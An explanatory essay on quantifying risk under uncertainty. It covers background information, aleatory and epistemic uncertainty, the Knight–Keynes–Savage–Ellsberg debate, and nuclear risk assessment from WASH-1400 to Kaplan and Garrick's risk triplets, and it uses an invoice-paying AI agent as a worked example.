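# Risk quantification under uncertainty and the role of background information in defining AI risk

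## What risk, uncertainty and background information mean

Risk is the possibility that something bad will happen. Quantifying a risk means assigning numbers to it, usually one for how likely the bad event is and one for how bad it would be. Insurers do this for house fires, engineers do it for reactors, and researchers and regulators have recently begun to do it for artificial intelligence. Assessors know only some things about a system, so two people with different knowledge can study the same system and reach different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake. This raises the question of whether a risk number describes the system itself or the system as it looks from a particular state of knowledge.

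The word "risk" has never had one agreed meaning. *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives examples where the word stands for an event (lung cancer is a risk), a cause (smoking is a risk) and a probability (the risk that a smoking-related disease shortens a smoker's life is about 50%). The Society for Risk Analysis, the field's professional association, tried early on to agree on a definition. The risk researcher Stan Kaplan, quoted in the textbook chapter *The Words of Risk Analysis*, says a committee worked for four years, gave up, and asked each author to explain his or her own usage. The society's current glossary (Society for Risk Analysis, 2018) gives seven definitions and lists the ways of measuring risk separately.

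### The basic terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, however likely or unlikely that harm is. A drum of solvent is the same hazard in a locked store as it is next to a furnace, but the risk is much higher next to the furnace. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, treats risk as depending on both the level of the hazard and how likely it is to cause harm.

*Severity* is how bad a consequence is, in a stated unit such as deaths or euros. The *expected loss* is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €5,000 and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of losing €5 million both have an expected loss of €5, although the larger loss could close a small firm. Some risk analysts regard expected loss as the only correct meaning of "risk", but the Society for Risk Analysis lists it as one metric among several and says that no metric is risk itself.

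*Frequency* is how often an event occurs, or would occur, in repeated trials. *Probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly the available information supports the claim that an event will occur. Many statisticians use "probability" for both, which causes trouble because the two can differ even in simple cases. For example, if a bent coin that nobody has tossed were tossed many times, the frequency of heads would almost certainly not be 1/2. But a person who doesn't know which side the bend favours has no reason to expect heads more than tails, so for her the probability of heads is 1/2.

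The Society for Risk Analysis gives two interpretations of a probability that expresses a person's judgment rather than a count. In the first, a probability of 0.3 means that the person is as uncertain about the event as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red. In the second, it means that the person considers 30 cents a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays one euro if the event occurs.

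### Background information

P(A|K) is the probability of event A given background information K. K is everything an assessor knows or assumes when stating the probability, including data, models and untested assumptions.

The bar comes from the ordinary rule for conditional probability, which divides the probability that two things are both true by the probability of the one taken as given:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

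The probability that a fair die lands on 1, given that it lands on an odd number, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3.

A probability depends on K even when nobody writes K down. A textbook may put the probability of rolling a six at 1/6 without stating any conditions, but as *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out, we know before the roll that the result will lie between one and six, and we assume that the die is fair. Without the assumption of fairness, the figure of 1/6 needs some other support. Writers leave K out because they expect the reader to share it, which is harmless for dice but less so for systems about which people know different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), some theorists go further and treat conditional probability as the basic notion, deriving unconditional probability from it.

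A change in K can greatly change a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of J. Doe, an American picked at random from the 275 million alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of them died during that year, so the probability that Doe died is 0.00873. Suppose K also includes the fact that Doe was at least 75 years old. About 1.36 million of the 16.6 million people in that age group died, so the probability rises to 0.082, more than nine times as high, although nothing about Doe has changed.

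In engineering, K also contains the analyst's model. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) describes a method for choosing a route on which an uncrewed vessel avoids collision and grounding. Its probabilities come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each point. The paper presents these probabilities as degrees of belief given K, which includes the layout of the network and the judgments behind the tables. The probabilities are only as good as this layout and these judgments, which people settle before the voyage. The network does not express any uncertainty about the judgments, a limitation that the paper acknowledges.

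### Two dice

Risk analysts divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance variation and remains even when the frequencies are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more information could reduce it.

Suppose a gambler has two dice. She knows that the first is fair. Someone has loaded the second so that one face comes up half the time and each of the other five comes up one time in ten, but she has no clue which face it is. For the fair die, the probability of a six is 1/6. For the loaded die there is a 1/6 probability that six is the favoured face, and the calculation runs:

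$$\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{6}$$

The two dice get the same number. The uncertainty behind it is different, and the difference shows as soon as she rolls them. Say that each die lands on six. For the fair die the probability of another six is still 1/6, since she already knew the frequency and the roll taught her nothing. For the loaded die she has learned something, and the rule for working out how much is *Bayes' theorem*. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence is its earlier probability, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the evidence overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

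$$P(H \mid E, K) = \frac{P(H \mid K) \times P(E \mid H, K)}{P(E \mid K)}$$

Here H is "six is the favoured face" and E is the six she just rolled. Before the roll, the probability of H was 1/6. The probability of a six if H is true is 1/2, and the overall probability of a six was 1/6. By the theorem, the probability of H is now 1/2. The probability that the next roll is also a six is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10, or 0.30.

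With enough rolls, she would find the favoured face and her epistemic uncertainty would nearly disappear, though she still could not predict the next roll. So before she has rolled the die, a probability of 1/6 alone does not show whether she has anything left to learn. Risk scientists later used the term "strength of knowledge" for how well the information behind a probability supports it.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the dice example suggests. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) considers a coin toss whose observer knows the positions and momenta of the molecules in the thumb, the coin, the table and the air. Quantum effects aside, that observer might be able to predict the outcome perfectly, in which case the apparent chance was only missing knowledge. Dawid suspects that nobody who speaks of the chance of heads means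 to include such detailed information. If so, what counts as aleatory depends on how much information people agree to consider. Known frequencies are rare in any case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, clear-cut instances occur only with idealized textbook devices, such as dice that everyone takes to be fair.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools without a person approving each one. This agent reads each invoice, checks it against the company's orders and sends the money. A wrongful payment, which goes to the wrong party or is for the wrong amount, costs the company €5,000 on average. Before the agent goes live, the company tests it on 1,000 invoices, and it makes no wrongful payments.

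Two people assess it. Ruth knows only the test record, while Daniel also knows how similar agents have performed.

The observed frequency of wrongful payments is zero, but Ruth would be rash to set her probability to zero. An agent that pays wrongly on average once in every 1,000 invoices would still get through 1,000 tests without an error about 37% of the time. Ruth can get a number from a model Dawid uses for a student's examination results. An urn starts with one red ball for success and one green ball for failure, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour. After 1,000 successes the urn holds 1,001 red balls and one green one, so the probability that the next draw is green is 1 in 1,002, or about 0.001. Ruth gets the same figure if she starts by treating every failure frequency between 0 and 1 as equally plausible and then applies Bayes' theorem. That starting point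 and her assumption that live invoices will be like the test invoices are both part of her K.

Daniel knows of five earlier agents of the same design. All five passed the same test without an error, and in live use they paid 10,000 invoices between them, 40 of them wrongly. He sees no reason to think that the new agent is better or worse, so his probability of a wrong payment is 0.004. His K must also include the belief that the test is easier than live use. If live invoices were just like test invoices, an agent with that error rate would have only about a 2% chance of a clean test, and five clean tests in a row would be extremely unlikely.

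| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Background information | 1,000 test runs, no wrongful payment | The same, plus the live record of five similar agents |
| Probability of a wrongful payment, per invoice | about 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Expected wrongful payments in 10,000 invoices | about 10 | 40 |
| Expected loss on 10,000 invoices | about €50,000 | €200,000 |

### One risk or two?

Ruth and Daniel are looking at the same software agent. Do they face one risk, which at least one of them has misjudged, or two different risks?

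One answer is that risk is a property of the world. On this view, the agent has some tendency to pay wrongly in live use, as a radium atom has some tendency to decay, and it would have that tendency even if nobody had ever tested it. Ruth and Daniel hold two estimates of this one quantity. Everyday speech favours this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who does not know whether the grass snake is poisonous. She is uncertain, but she runs no risk of being poisoned because the snake has no poison. The view also fits the idea that a danger can exist before anyone has evidence for it. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026), which applies the logic of possibility and necessity to risk management, includes a category for risks that are real in the actual case although the evidence does not securely establish them. An agent with a flaw that the 1,000 tests could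 not reveal would belong in this category.

It is hard to say what the property is. If it is a frequency, it must be measured over a set of repeated trials, and there are many sets to choose from: all agents that pay invoices, agents of this design, this agent on this company's invoices, or this agent in a month when a fraudster is at work. Each set may have a different frequency. This is the reference class problem. A reference class is a group of cases similar enough to the case at hand to supply a frequency for it. Dawid illustrates the problem with Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. Karl's record in other subjects gives one frequency of failure and the other students' record in statistics gives another, and either can seem like the right measure of his risk. Narrowing the group until it matches the individual in every respect does not help, because the group then contains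 only that individual.

The other answer is that risk is relative to information. Ruth's number is the risk given her K, and Daniel's is the risk given his, so there are two risks, or at least two correct statements of risk. *Probability, propensity and probabilities of propensities (and of probabilities)* (2016) argues for this view of probability using the example of a closed box of black and white balls. People revise their probabilities as they learn more about the contents, while nothing inside the box changes, so the paper concludes that the probability is "certainly not in the box".

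Dawid argues that we can test probabilities against events without assuming that a true probability exists, so risk defined this way need not be a matter of opinion. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many different days, it should rain on about 30% of them. Two forecasters with different information can both meet this standard and still disagree about tomorrow. But over the days when the less informed forecaster says 40%, the better informed forecaster's probabilities should average 40%, even though they vary from day to day. Similarly, Ruth's 0.001 could be right on average across agents of all designs that pass the test, and Daniel's 0.004 could be right for agents of this design.

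A harder objection is that if risk is relative to information, the company can lower its figure from 0.004 to 0.001 by not asking Daniel. Dawid holds that anyone who has the more detailed information should use it instead of the cruder average. People who think risk is a property of the world will say this advice makes sense only because Daniel's number is closer to the real risk. Their opponents can answer that it is better to decide with more information than with less.

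The choice between the two answers matters when someone writes a rule. Suppose the company forbids any agent whose probability of a wrongful payment exceeds 0.002 per invoice. If risk is a property of the world, the agent either meets that limit or does not, and the company has to find out which. If risk is relative to information, the agent meets the limit given Ruth's K but not given Daniel's, and the rule is incomplete until the company specifies whose information counts.

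## Can all uncertainty be measured? The debate from 1921 to 1989

Ruth and Daniel disagreed about the invoice agent, but each had enough information to state a number. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers argued for much of the twentieth century about whether people always have enough. If they do, a single probability can sum up everything in K that matters for a decision. Otherwise, some statements of risk need a range, or a separate note on how little information supports the number.

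### Knight and Keynes

The American economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, wanted to explain why businesses make profits. Under perfect competition, prices should fall until they only just cover costs, and chance alone does not change this. A champagne producer who knows what share of his bottles will burst in the cellar can add the loss to the price, as he does with wages. An insurer that covers thousands of buildings can treat fire losses the same way, although the owner of a single building can't. Knight concluded that profit must come from uncertainty that nobody can turn into a fixed cost.

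Knight described three ways of arriving at a probability. For a perfect die, a mathematician can calculate it without throwing the die. For a fire, someone has to count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory has to rely on an estimate, because he can't calculate the probability and his situation is too unlike any other for a count to mean much. Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure by calculating or counting, and kept "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's, where the assessor has no usable reference class. He admitted that the distinction is a matter of degree. One could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the result.

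Decision theorists still use a version of this division. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they say people decide "under risk" when they know the relevant probabilities and "under uncertainty" when they know only some of them or none. When people treat a real decision as one under risk, they are nearly always choosing to simplify it.

Knight thought that a manufacturer's actions depend as much on his confidence in an estimate as on the estimate itself. But he also held that when someone faces a single, isolated decision, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He imagined two men in front of an urn of red and black balls. One knows only the colours, while the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. If the less informed man has to bet, Knight wrote, he must act as if the chances were equal.

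John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in 1921. He treated probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, and Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, credits him with the first systematic statement of this view. Keynes noticed that new evidence, whether it raises or lowers a probability, increases what he called the *weight* of the argument, because the conclusion now has a more substantial basis. Suppose someone knows nothing about a coin and gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she then tosses it 1,000 times and sees 500 heads, her probability is still 1/2, but it has far more weight.

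Keynes had no general way to measure weight, and he thought people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. But he kept the idea, and *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote in the *General Theory* where he distinguishes "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers the reader back to his chapter on weight.

### Bets as a measure of belief

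In 1926 the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's belief by how she acts on it, particularly by the bets she will take. Someone who believes a thing to degree 1/3 will bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar approach. Neither method requires a record of similar cases. Knight's manufacturer can name his fair price for a ticket that pays €1 if the larger factory makes a profit within five years. If he says 40 cents, his probability is 0.4, even though Knight called this kind of uncertainty unmeasurable.

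Only prices that follow the rules of probability protect him from a guaranteed loss. Suppose he values the ticket on a profit at 60 cents and a ticket on no profit at 50 cents. A stranger can sell him both for €1.10. Exactly one of them will pay €1, so he loses 10 cents whatever happens. If his two prices add up to less than €1, the stranger can buy both tickets from him instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

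The argument assumes that he would buy and sell each ticket at the same price. He might instead pay at most 30 cents for the ticket on a profit and sell it for no less than 50. If he would also pay at most 50 cents for the ticket on no profit and sell it for no less than 70, the stranger cannot trap him. His prices then give a range of 0.3 to 0.5 for the probability of a profit. This is an *imprecise probability*, a range or set of probabilities used when the available information does not support a single number.

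The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the single-number view its most complete form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences between acts meet seven conditions chooses as if she had one definite probability for every event and always took the act with the highest expected utility. *Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and *expected utility* is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Savage's theory allows two people with the same information to have different probabilities for the same event, a view the physicist E. T. Jaynes later rejected.

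The most important condition here is the *sure-thing principle*. If two acts have the same result when some event occurs, that shared result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if a storm would cancel both the morning train and the morning bus, a traveller should choose between them by considering only mornings without a storm. If she would take the train on learning that there is no storm, she should already prefer it before seeing the forecast.

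Savage offered his conditions as standards, not as a description of how people always behave, and he asked readers whether they would want to meet them. He also conceded that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and that his theory did not represent this difference.

### Ellsberg's 90 balls

The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, looked for choices in which reasonable people would reject these standards even after thinking them over. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The chooser picks between bets A and B, then between C and D.

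| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 30 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 60 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | 30 to 90 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 60 |

Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred A to B and D to C. No single set of probabilities fits this pair of choices. Write r and b for the chooser's probabilities of red and black, and u for her utility. Then

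$$EU(A) - EU(B) = (r - b)\,[u(\$100) - u(\$0)] = EU(C) - EU(D)$$

The probability of yellow cancels out because C and D both pay $100 on yellow. If she prefers A to B, the left side is positive, so the right side is too, and she should prefer C to D. Choosing A implies that red is more probable than black, while choosing D implies the opposite. An ordinary dislike of gambling cannot explain choosing both A and D, since the equation holds for any utility function.

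The choices also break the sure-thing principle. A and B pay the same on yellow, and so do C and D. The pairs differ only in the size of that shared payment, which by Savage's standard should not affect the choice. It does affect many people's choices, because adding $100 on yellow changes which bet has a known number of winning balls. Ellsberg used the term *ambiguity* for this lack of good information about the odds. It can arise because there is little information, because the information is unreliable, or because experts contradict each other.

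Ellsberg did not report how many people made each choice. He put hypothetical choices to colleagues and seminar audiences because he wanted considered answers rather than a sample of the public. Some economists, including Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others broke them and stood by their choices after going over the conflict, as Savage did when Ellsberg last tested him. Their decision matters because Savage's claim that his theory describes rational choice rests on people accepting the axioms after reflection. A minority preferred B and C, the bets with unknown numbers of winning balls, which breaks the principle just as clearly.

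In another of Ellsberg's examples, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People typically don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, yet they prefer to bet on the urn with known contents, whichever colour they bet on. Ellsberg discovered afterwards that Knight had made almost the same comparison, and that people's answers contradicted Knight's view that someone who doesn't know the proportion must treat the chances of red and black as equal.

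The decision theorist Howard Raiffa defended Savage by adding a fair coin toss to the bets. One plan takes A on heads and D on tails, and the other takes B on heads and C on tails. Raiffa argued that someone who prefers A to B and D to C should prefer the first plan. But the two plans are equally good, because each wins half the time whatever colour is drawn. If the ball is red, for example, A and C pay while B and D do not, so the first plan wins on heads and the second on tails. A preference for either plan therefore looks like a mistake. Ellsberg replied that the coin had changed the problem. Tossing it turns B and C, two bets with unknown chances, into a single bet with a known chance, which his subjects had not been offered.

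### What later experiments found

The economist John Chipman had already run a similar test with real money. In one session, participants could win 25 cents by drawing the head of a broken match from a box. One box held 50 heads and 50 stems. Participants did not know the contents of the other, but a sample of ten from it had contained five of each. According to Ellsberg, Chipman's results strongly supported his own finding. Experimenters in the 1960s and 1970s found that people often and systematically make Ellsberg's choices. According to *A Variation on Ellsberg*, a majority typically bet on the colour whose number they know when the prize is $20.

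How much people dislike ambiguity depends on whether they can compare an ambiguous bet with one whose odds they know. In 1995 the psychologists Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked 141 Stanford students how much they would pay for a chance to win $100 by guessing which colour would be drawn. Students who priced both bets offered an average of about $24 when they knew the colours were evenly split and about $15 when they did not know the split. Students who priced only one bet offered an average of about $18, whichever bet it was.

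In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used an urn with ten red balls and twenty that were black or white in unknown proportion. They looked for the chance of drawing red at which each participant was indifferent between two bets. The old rule of treating unknown possibilities as equally likely predicted the answers better than rival theories, and aversion to ambiguity appeared only as a secondary effect. These results count against treating Ellsberg's pattern as a fixed feature of how people choose, but they do not settle whether people who choose this way, and stand by their choices, are making a mistake.

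### The worst-case rule

Ellsberg proposed a rule for choosing when the available information allows more than one probability distribution. The chooser picks the distribution that seems most plausible, then rates each act by a weighted average of its expected utility under that estimate and its lowest expected utility under any of the allowed distributions. The less she trusts the estimate, the more weight she gives the worst case. According to RAND's summary of Ellsberg, people who choose this way act conservatively without expecting the worst.

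In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a simpler rule the kind of foundation that Savage had given his. They weakened his conditions on preferences and proved that anyone who meets the weaker ones chooses as if she had a set of probabilities, calculated each act's expected utility under every member of the set, and judged the act by the lowest result. With M for the set, she picks the act f with the highest value of

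$$V(f) = \min_{p \in M} EU_p(f)$$

In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is 1/3. The probability of black, λ, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − λ. Let winning have a utility of 1 and losing a utility of 0.

| Bet | Expected utility | Worst case | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | the same for every mix | 1/3 |
| B | λ | no black balls | 0 |
| C | 1 − λ | 60 black balls | 1/3 |
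| D | 2/3 | the same for every mix | 2/3 |

The rule ranks A above B and D above C, which is Ellsberg's pattern. It can do so because she judges B as if the urn held no black balls and C as if it held 60, instead of using a single probability for both. The order can stay the same with a narrower set. If she is confident that there are between 20 and 40 black balls, for example, B is worth 2/9 and C is worth 5/9. If the set shrinks to one probability, the rule becomes Savage's.

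The same calculation works for the invoice agent. Suppose a manager can't decide between Ruth's 0.001 and Daniel's 0.004 and allows every probability in between. The agent saves €12 of staff time on each invoice, and a wrongful payment costs €5,000. The expected loss per invoice is between €5 and €20, so the net result is between a gain of €7 and a loss of €8. If she cares only about expected money, she should leave the agent switched off under the worst-case rule. A follower of Savage would have to settle on one probability and would switch the agent on if it were below 0.0024. With the worst-case rule, the manager doesn't have to invent a single probability, but she still has to decide where the range ends, and her answer depends entirely on its upper end.

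The worst-case rule does not describe the behaviour of the minority who seek out ambiguity. It also fails to explain how people choose in a game where ambiguity can only help. A player draws a ball from an urn, puts it back, draws again, and wins if the two balls have the same colour. With 50 red and 50 blue balls, the chance of winning is 1/2. With 70 of one colour and 30 of the other, it is 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58, and no mix gives less than 1/2. When experimenters offered about 700 Americans a choice between the 50–50 urn and one with an unknown mix, more than half still preferred the 50–50 urn, which the rule gives them no reason to do.

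### Changing plans after learning something

A more serious problem for the rule, as a standard of good choice, comes up when information arrives in stages. Return to bets C and D, and suppose that somebody will tell the chooser whether the ball is yellow before she sees its exact colour. She starts out preferring D, which is worth 2/3 to her against 1/3 for C. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay. If it isn't, she updates every probability in her set by Bayes' theorem:

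$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{1/3}{1/3 + \lambda}, \qquad P(\text{black} \mid \text{not yellow}) = \frac{\lambda}{1/3 + \lambda}$$

The probability of red now ranges from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black from 0 to 2/3. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for C, which wins on red, and 0 for D, which wins on black. So she now prefers C, although she knew from the start that this news would reverse her preference and that the other news would not change it.

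This can cost her money. Suppose she owns C and pays $5 to exchange it for D. If the ball is not yellow, she pays another $5 to change back. If it is yellow, her first $5 bought nothing. Either way she ends up worse off than if she had kept C. She might even pay to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, while a follower of Savage would never pay to avoid free information.

Defenders of the rule answer that she can look ahead, see that she would change back, and refuse the first exchange. That avoids the wasted payments, but it leaves her with C when she would rather have committed herself to D. They also answer that she can choose a plan at the start and stick to it, but she must then later act against what the rule recommends at that point.

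The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a different remedy in 2003. They restrict the set of probabilities so that worst-case judgments made before and after the expected news agree. In this example, the set must then include every combination of an allowed probability of yellow and an allowed probability of red given "not yellow". One such combination gives yellow a probability of 0 and red a probability of 1, so the worst case for D is 0. The chooser is consistent over time because she no longer uses her knowledge that 60 of the 90 balls would win.

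### When new information widens the range

The other main objection is that new information can widen a range, which philosophers call *dilation*. A friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and then draws a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Before she reports anything, the probability of heads is 1/2. She then says truthfully that she got either heads and a black ball or tails and a yellow one.

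If a quarter of the balls are black, the probability of heads with black is 1/8 and the probability of tails with yellow is 3/8. Given her report, the probability of heads is 1/8 divided by 1/2, or 1/4, which equals the share of black balls in the urn. The same holds for any other share. Since that share could be anything from 0 to 1, her report widens the probability of heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole range. The opposite report, heads with yellow or tails with black, would have widened it just as much. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would pay up to 50 cents for a €1 ticket on heads before the report and nothing after it, whichever report the friend gives.

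Critics find it absurd that a person can know in advance that any answer will make her less certain about a fair coin. The usual reply is that, after the report, the bet also depends on the urn. The coin landed heads only if the ball was black, and she has no idea how many balls are black. A follower of Savage who considers black and yellow equally likely keeps her probability at 1/2, but that figure now rests on her guess about the urn as well as her knowledge of the coin.

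Dilation also makes it harder to turn Keynes's idea of weight into a number. The philosopher Henry Kyburg suggested measuring weight by how imprecise a probability is. Peden (2018) develops and defends this approach in *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'*. But if a narrower range always means more weight, the friend's report has reduced the weight behind the probability of heads, and Keynes held that new evidence never reduces weight.

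## Nuclear safety and risk as a set of scenarios, 1975 to 1996

To state how safe a reactor was, nuclear engineers needed the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, but no commercial reactor had ever had one, so they had no accident record to estimate it from. A 1957 government study had put an upper limit on the harm a large accident could do, but nobody at the time thought the probability could be estimated. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, set out to calculate both the probability and the harm.

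The team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated the probability of a core melt from the probabilities of smaller failures. An *event tree* starts from a mishap such as a broken pipe and traces what happens if each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts from a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, a break without cooling happens once in 100,000 years. If one earthquake can cause both, the combination happens more often, so analysts must also estimate the probability of these *common-cause failures*.

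Nobody had done this for a reactor before. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely, and the official Stephen Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The commission sounded more certain once the study was done. In a press release, it put the chance that a reactor accident would kill a person living near a plant at one in five billion per year, a passage quoted in a policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), later sent to Congress.

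### The Lewis review

After Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study, the commission asked seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. It allowed for its results to be off by a factor of 5. The reviewers thought this was too small but said they had no time to work out a better number.

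Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. The team wanted the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the probability for all three is 10⁻⁴ multiplied by itself three times, or 10⁻¹². If instead every hundredth failure of a rod takes the others with it, the probability is 10⁻⁶. The team took these figures as lower and upper bounds. It then assumed a *log-normal* distribution, which is symmetrical on a scale of powers of ten, and so took the midpoint on that scale. A normal distribution, which is symmetrical on an ordinary scale, gives a very different midpoint:

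$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{-12} + 10^{-6}}{2} \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$$

The second answer is 500 times the first, and the team had no data about the rods to support one over the other. The reviewers wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They advised analysts with so little data to state bounds instead of a single number, which amounts to using an imprecise probability, and to carry the bounds through to the final result. They added that bounds as far apart as these would be useless.

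The reviewers accepted the use of judgment in principle. They pointed out that racetrack odds are people's opinions and that, over many races, they match the results remarkably well. The study had used judgment only for single steps in an accident, mostly steps that experienced engineers knew well, and never for the overall probability of a core melt. The reviewers complained that readers often couldn't tell whether a number came from data, a model or somebody's opinion.

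In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Hendrie told Congress that the commission no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. It still wanted its staff to use the method more widely, especially to compare accident sequences. Such comparisons are more reliable than absolute figures because an error that affects both sequences equally cancels out.

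Others in the industry interpreted the same evidence differently. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in *Nuclear Technology*, the Electric Power Research Institute conceded that the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds might be too narrow but denied that they were necessarily "greatly" so. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average risk figure was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

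Ten weeks after the commission's statement, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of a reactor core melted. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the regulator was neglecting the study's findings about small leaks and human error.

### The rattlesnake and the triplets

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) tried to give this work a firmer basis by defining risk precisely. In one of their opening examples, someone who will inherit either $1 million or $2 million faces uncertainty but no risk, because risk also requires a possible loss.

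Kaplan and Garrick's best-known example is a true story from Los Angeles, where someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If asked, the man would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer. They dislike the phrase "perceived risk" because it implies that some other, absolute kind of risk exists, and they hold that every attempt to identify an absolute risk ends with somebody else's perception.

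The example supports Kaplan and Garrick less than they suggest. Most people would say that the man was in danger all along and didn't know it. Kaplan and Garrick can answer that the snake was a hazard, which exists regardless of the observer, and that "risk" should include what the observer knows. But learning about the snake would raise the probability the man assigns to being bitten if he reaches in, while lowering his actual chance of a bite, because he will keep his hand out. They acknowledge the second effect elsewhere in the paper, where they count awareness as a safeguard and say that a hole in the road is less of a risk to a driver who knows it is there.

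Kaplan and Garrick then define risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a *risk triplet* of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \qquad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

For example, Ruth put the probability of a wrongful payment by the invoice agent at about 0.001 per invoice, with an average loss of €5,000. Suppose she now splits wrongful payments into three scenarios, at most one of which can happen to any invoice.

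| Scenario | Probability per invoice | Loss | Probability of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a supplier twice | 0.0009 | €1,000 | 0.001 |
| The agent pays a forged invoice | 0.00009 | €20,000 | 0.0001 |
| A fraudster changes a supplier's bank details before a large payment | 0.00001 | €230,000 | 0.00001 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom row upward. These totals form a staircase when plotted against the losses. Each row represents a category of scenarios with slightly different losses, since forged invoices vary in size, so Kaplan and Garrick smooth the staircase into a *risk curve*. When damage has several dimensions, the curve becomes a surface. They give an example for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, in which the surface shows the probability that at least a given number of people receive at least a given dose of radiation.

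### Why they reject "probability times consequence"

Many engineers defined risk as probability times consequence. For a single scenario, this definition treats an unlikely, severe loss as equal to a likelier, smaller one if the products are the same. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 0.001% chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $1,000, although only the second could ruin a firm with $1 million in the bank.

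With several scenarios, probability times consequence gives the average of the risk curve, which is €5 per invoice for the invoice agent. This average doesn't show that the 1% of wrongful payments involving changed bank details account for 46% of the expected loss. A manager who knew only the average might spend her money on preventing double payments, which are ten times as frequent as forged invoices but cost the company half as much overall.

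A follower of Savage could reply that his theory maximises expected utility, not expected money. If losing $100 million would destroy the firm, its utility should fall by more than 1,000 times as much as it would for a loss of $100,000, and expected utility will then rank the two gambles correctly. Kaplan and Garrick accept that a utility function can reduce a curve to one number, but only with "a great loss of information". They would prefer to show the decision-maker both curves and ask whether the safer design is worth its extra price. This division of labour is sensible because the utility function belongs to whoever bears the loss, and an analyst who reports only one number has already made part of the decision.

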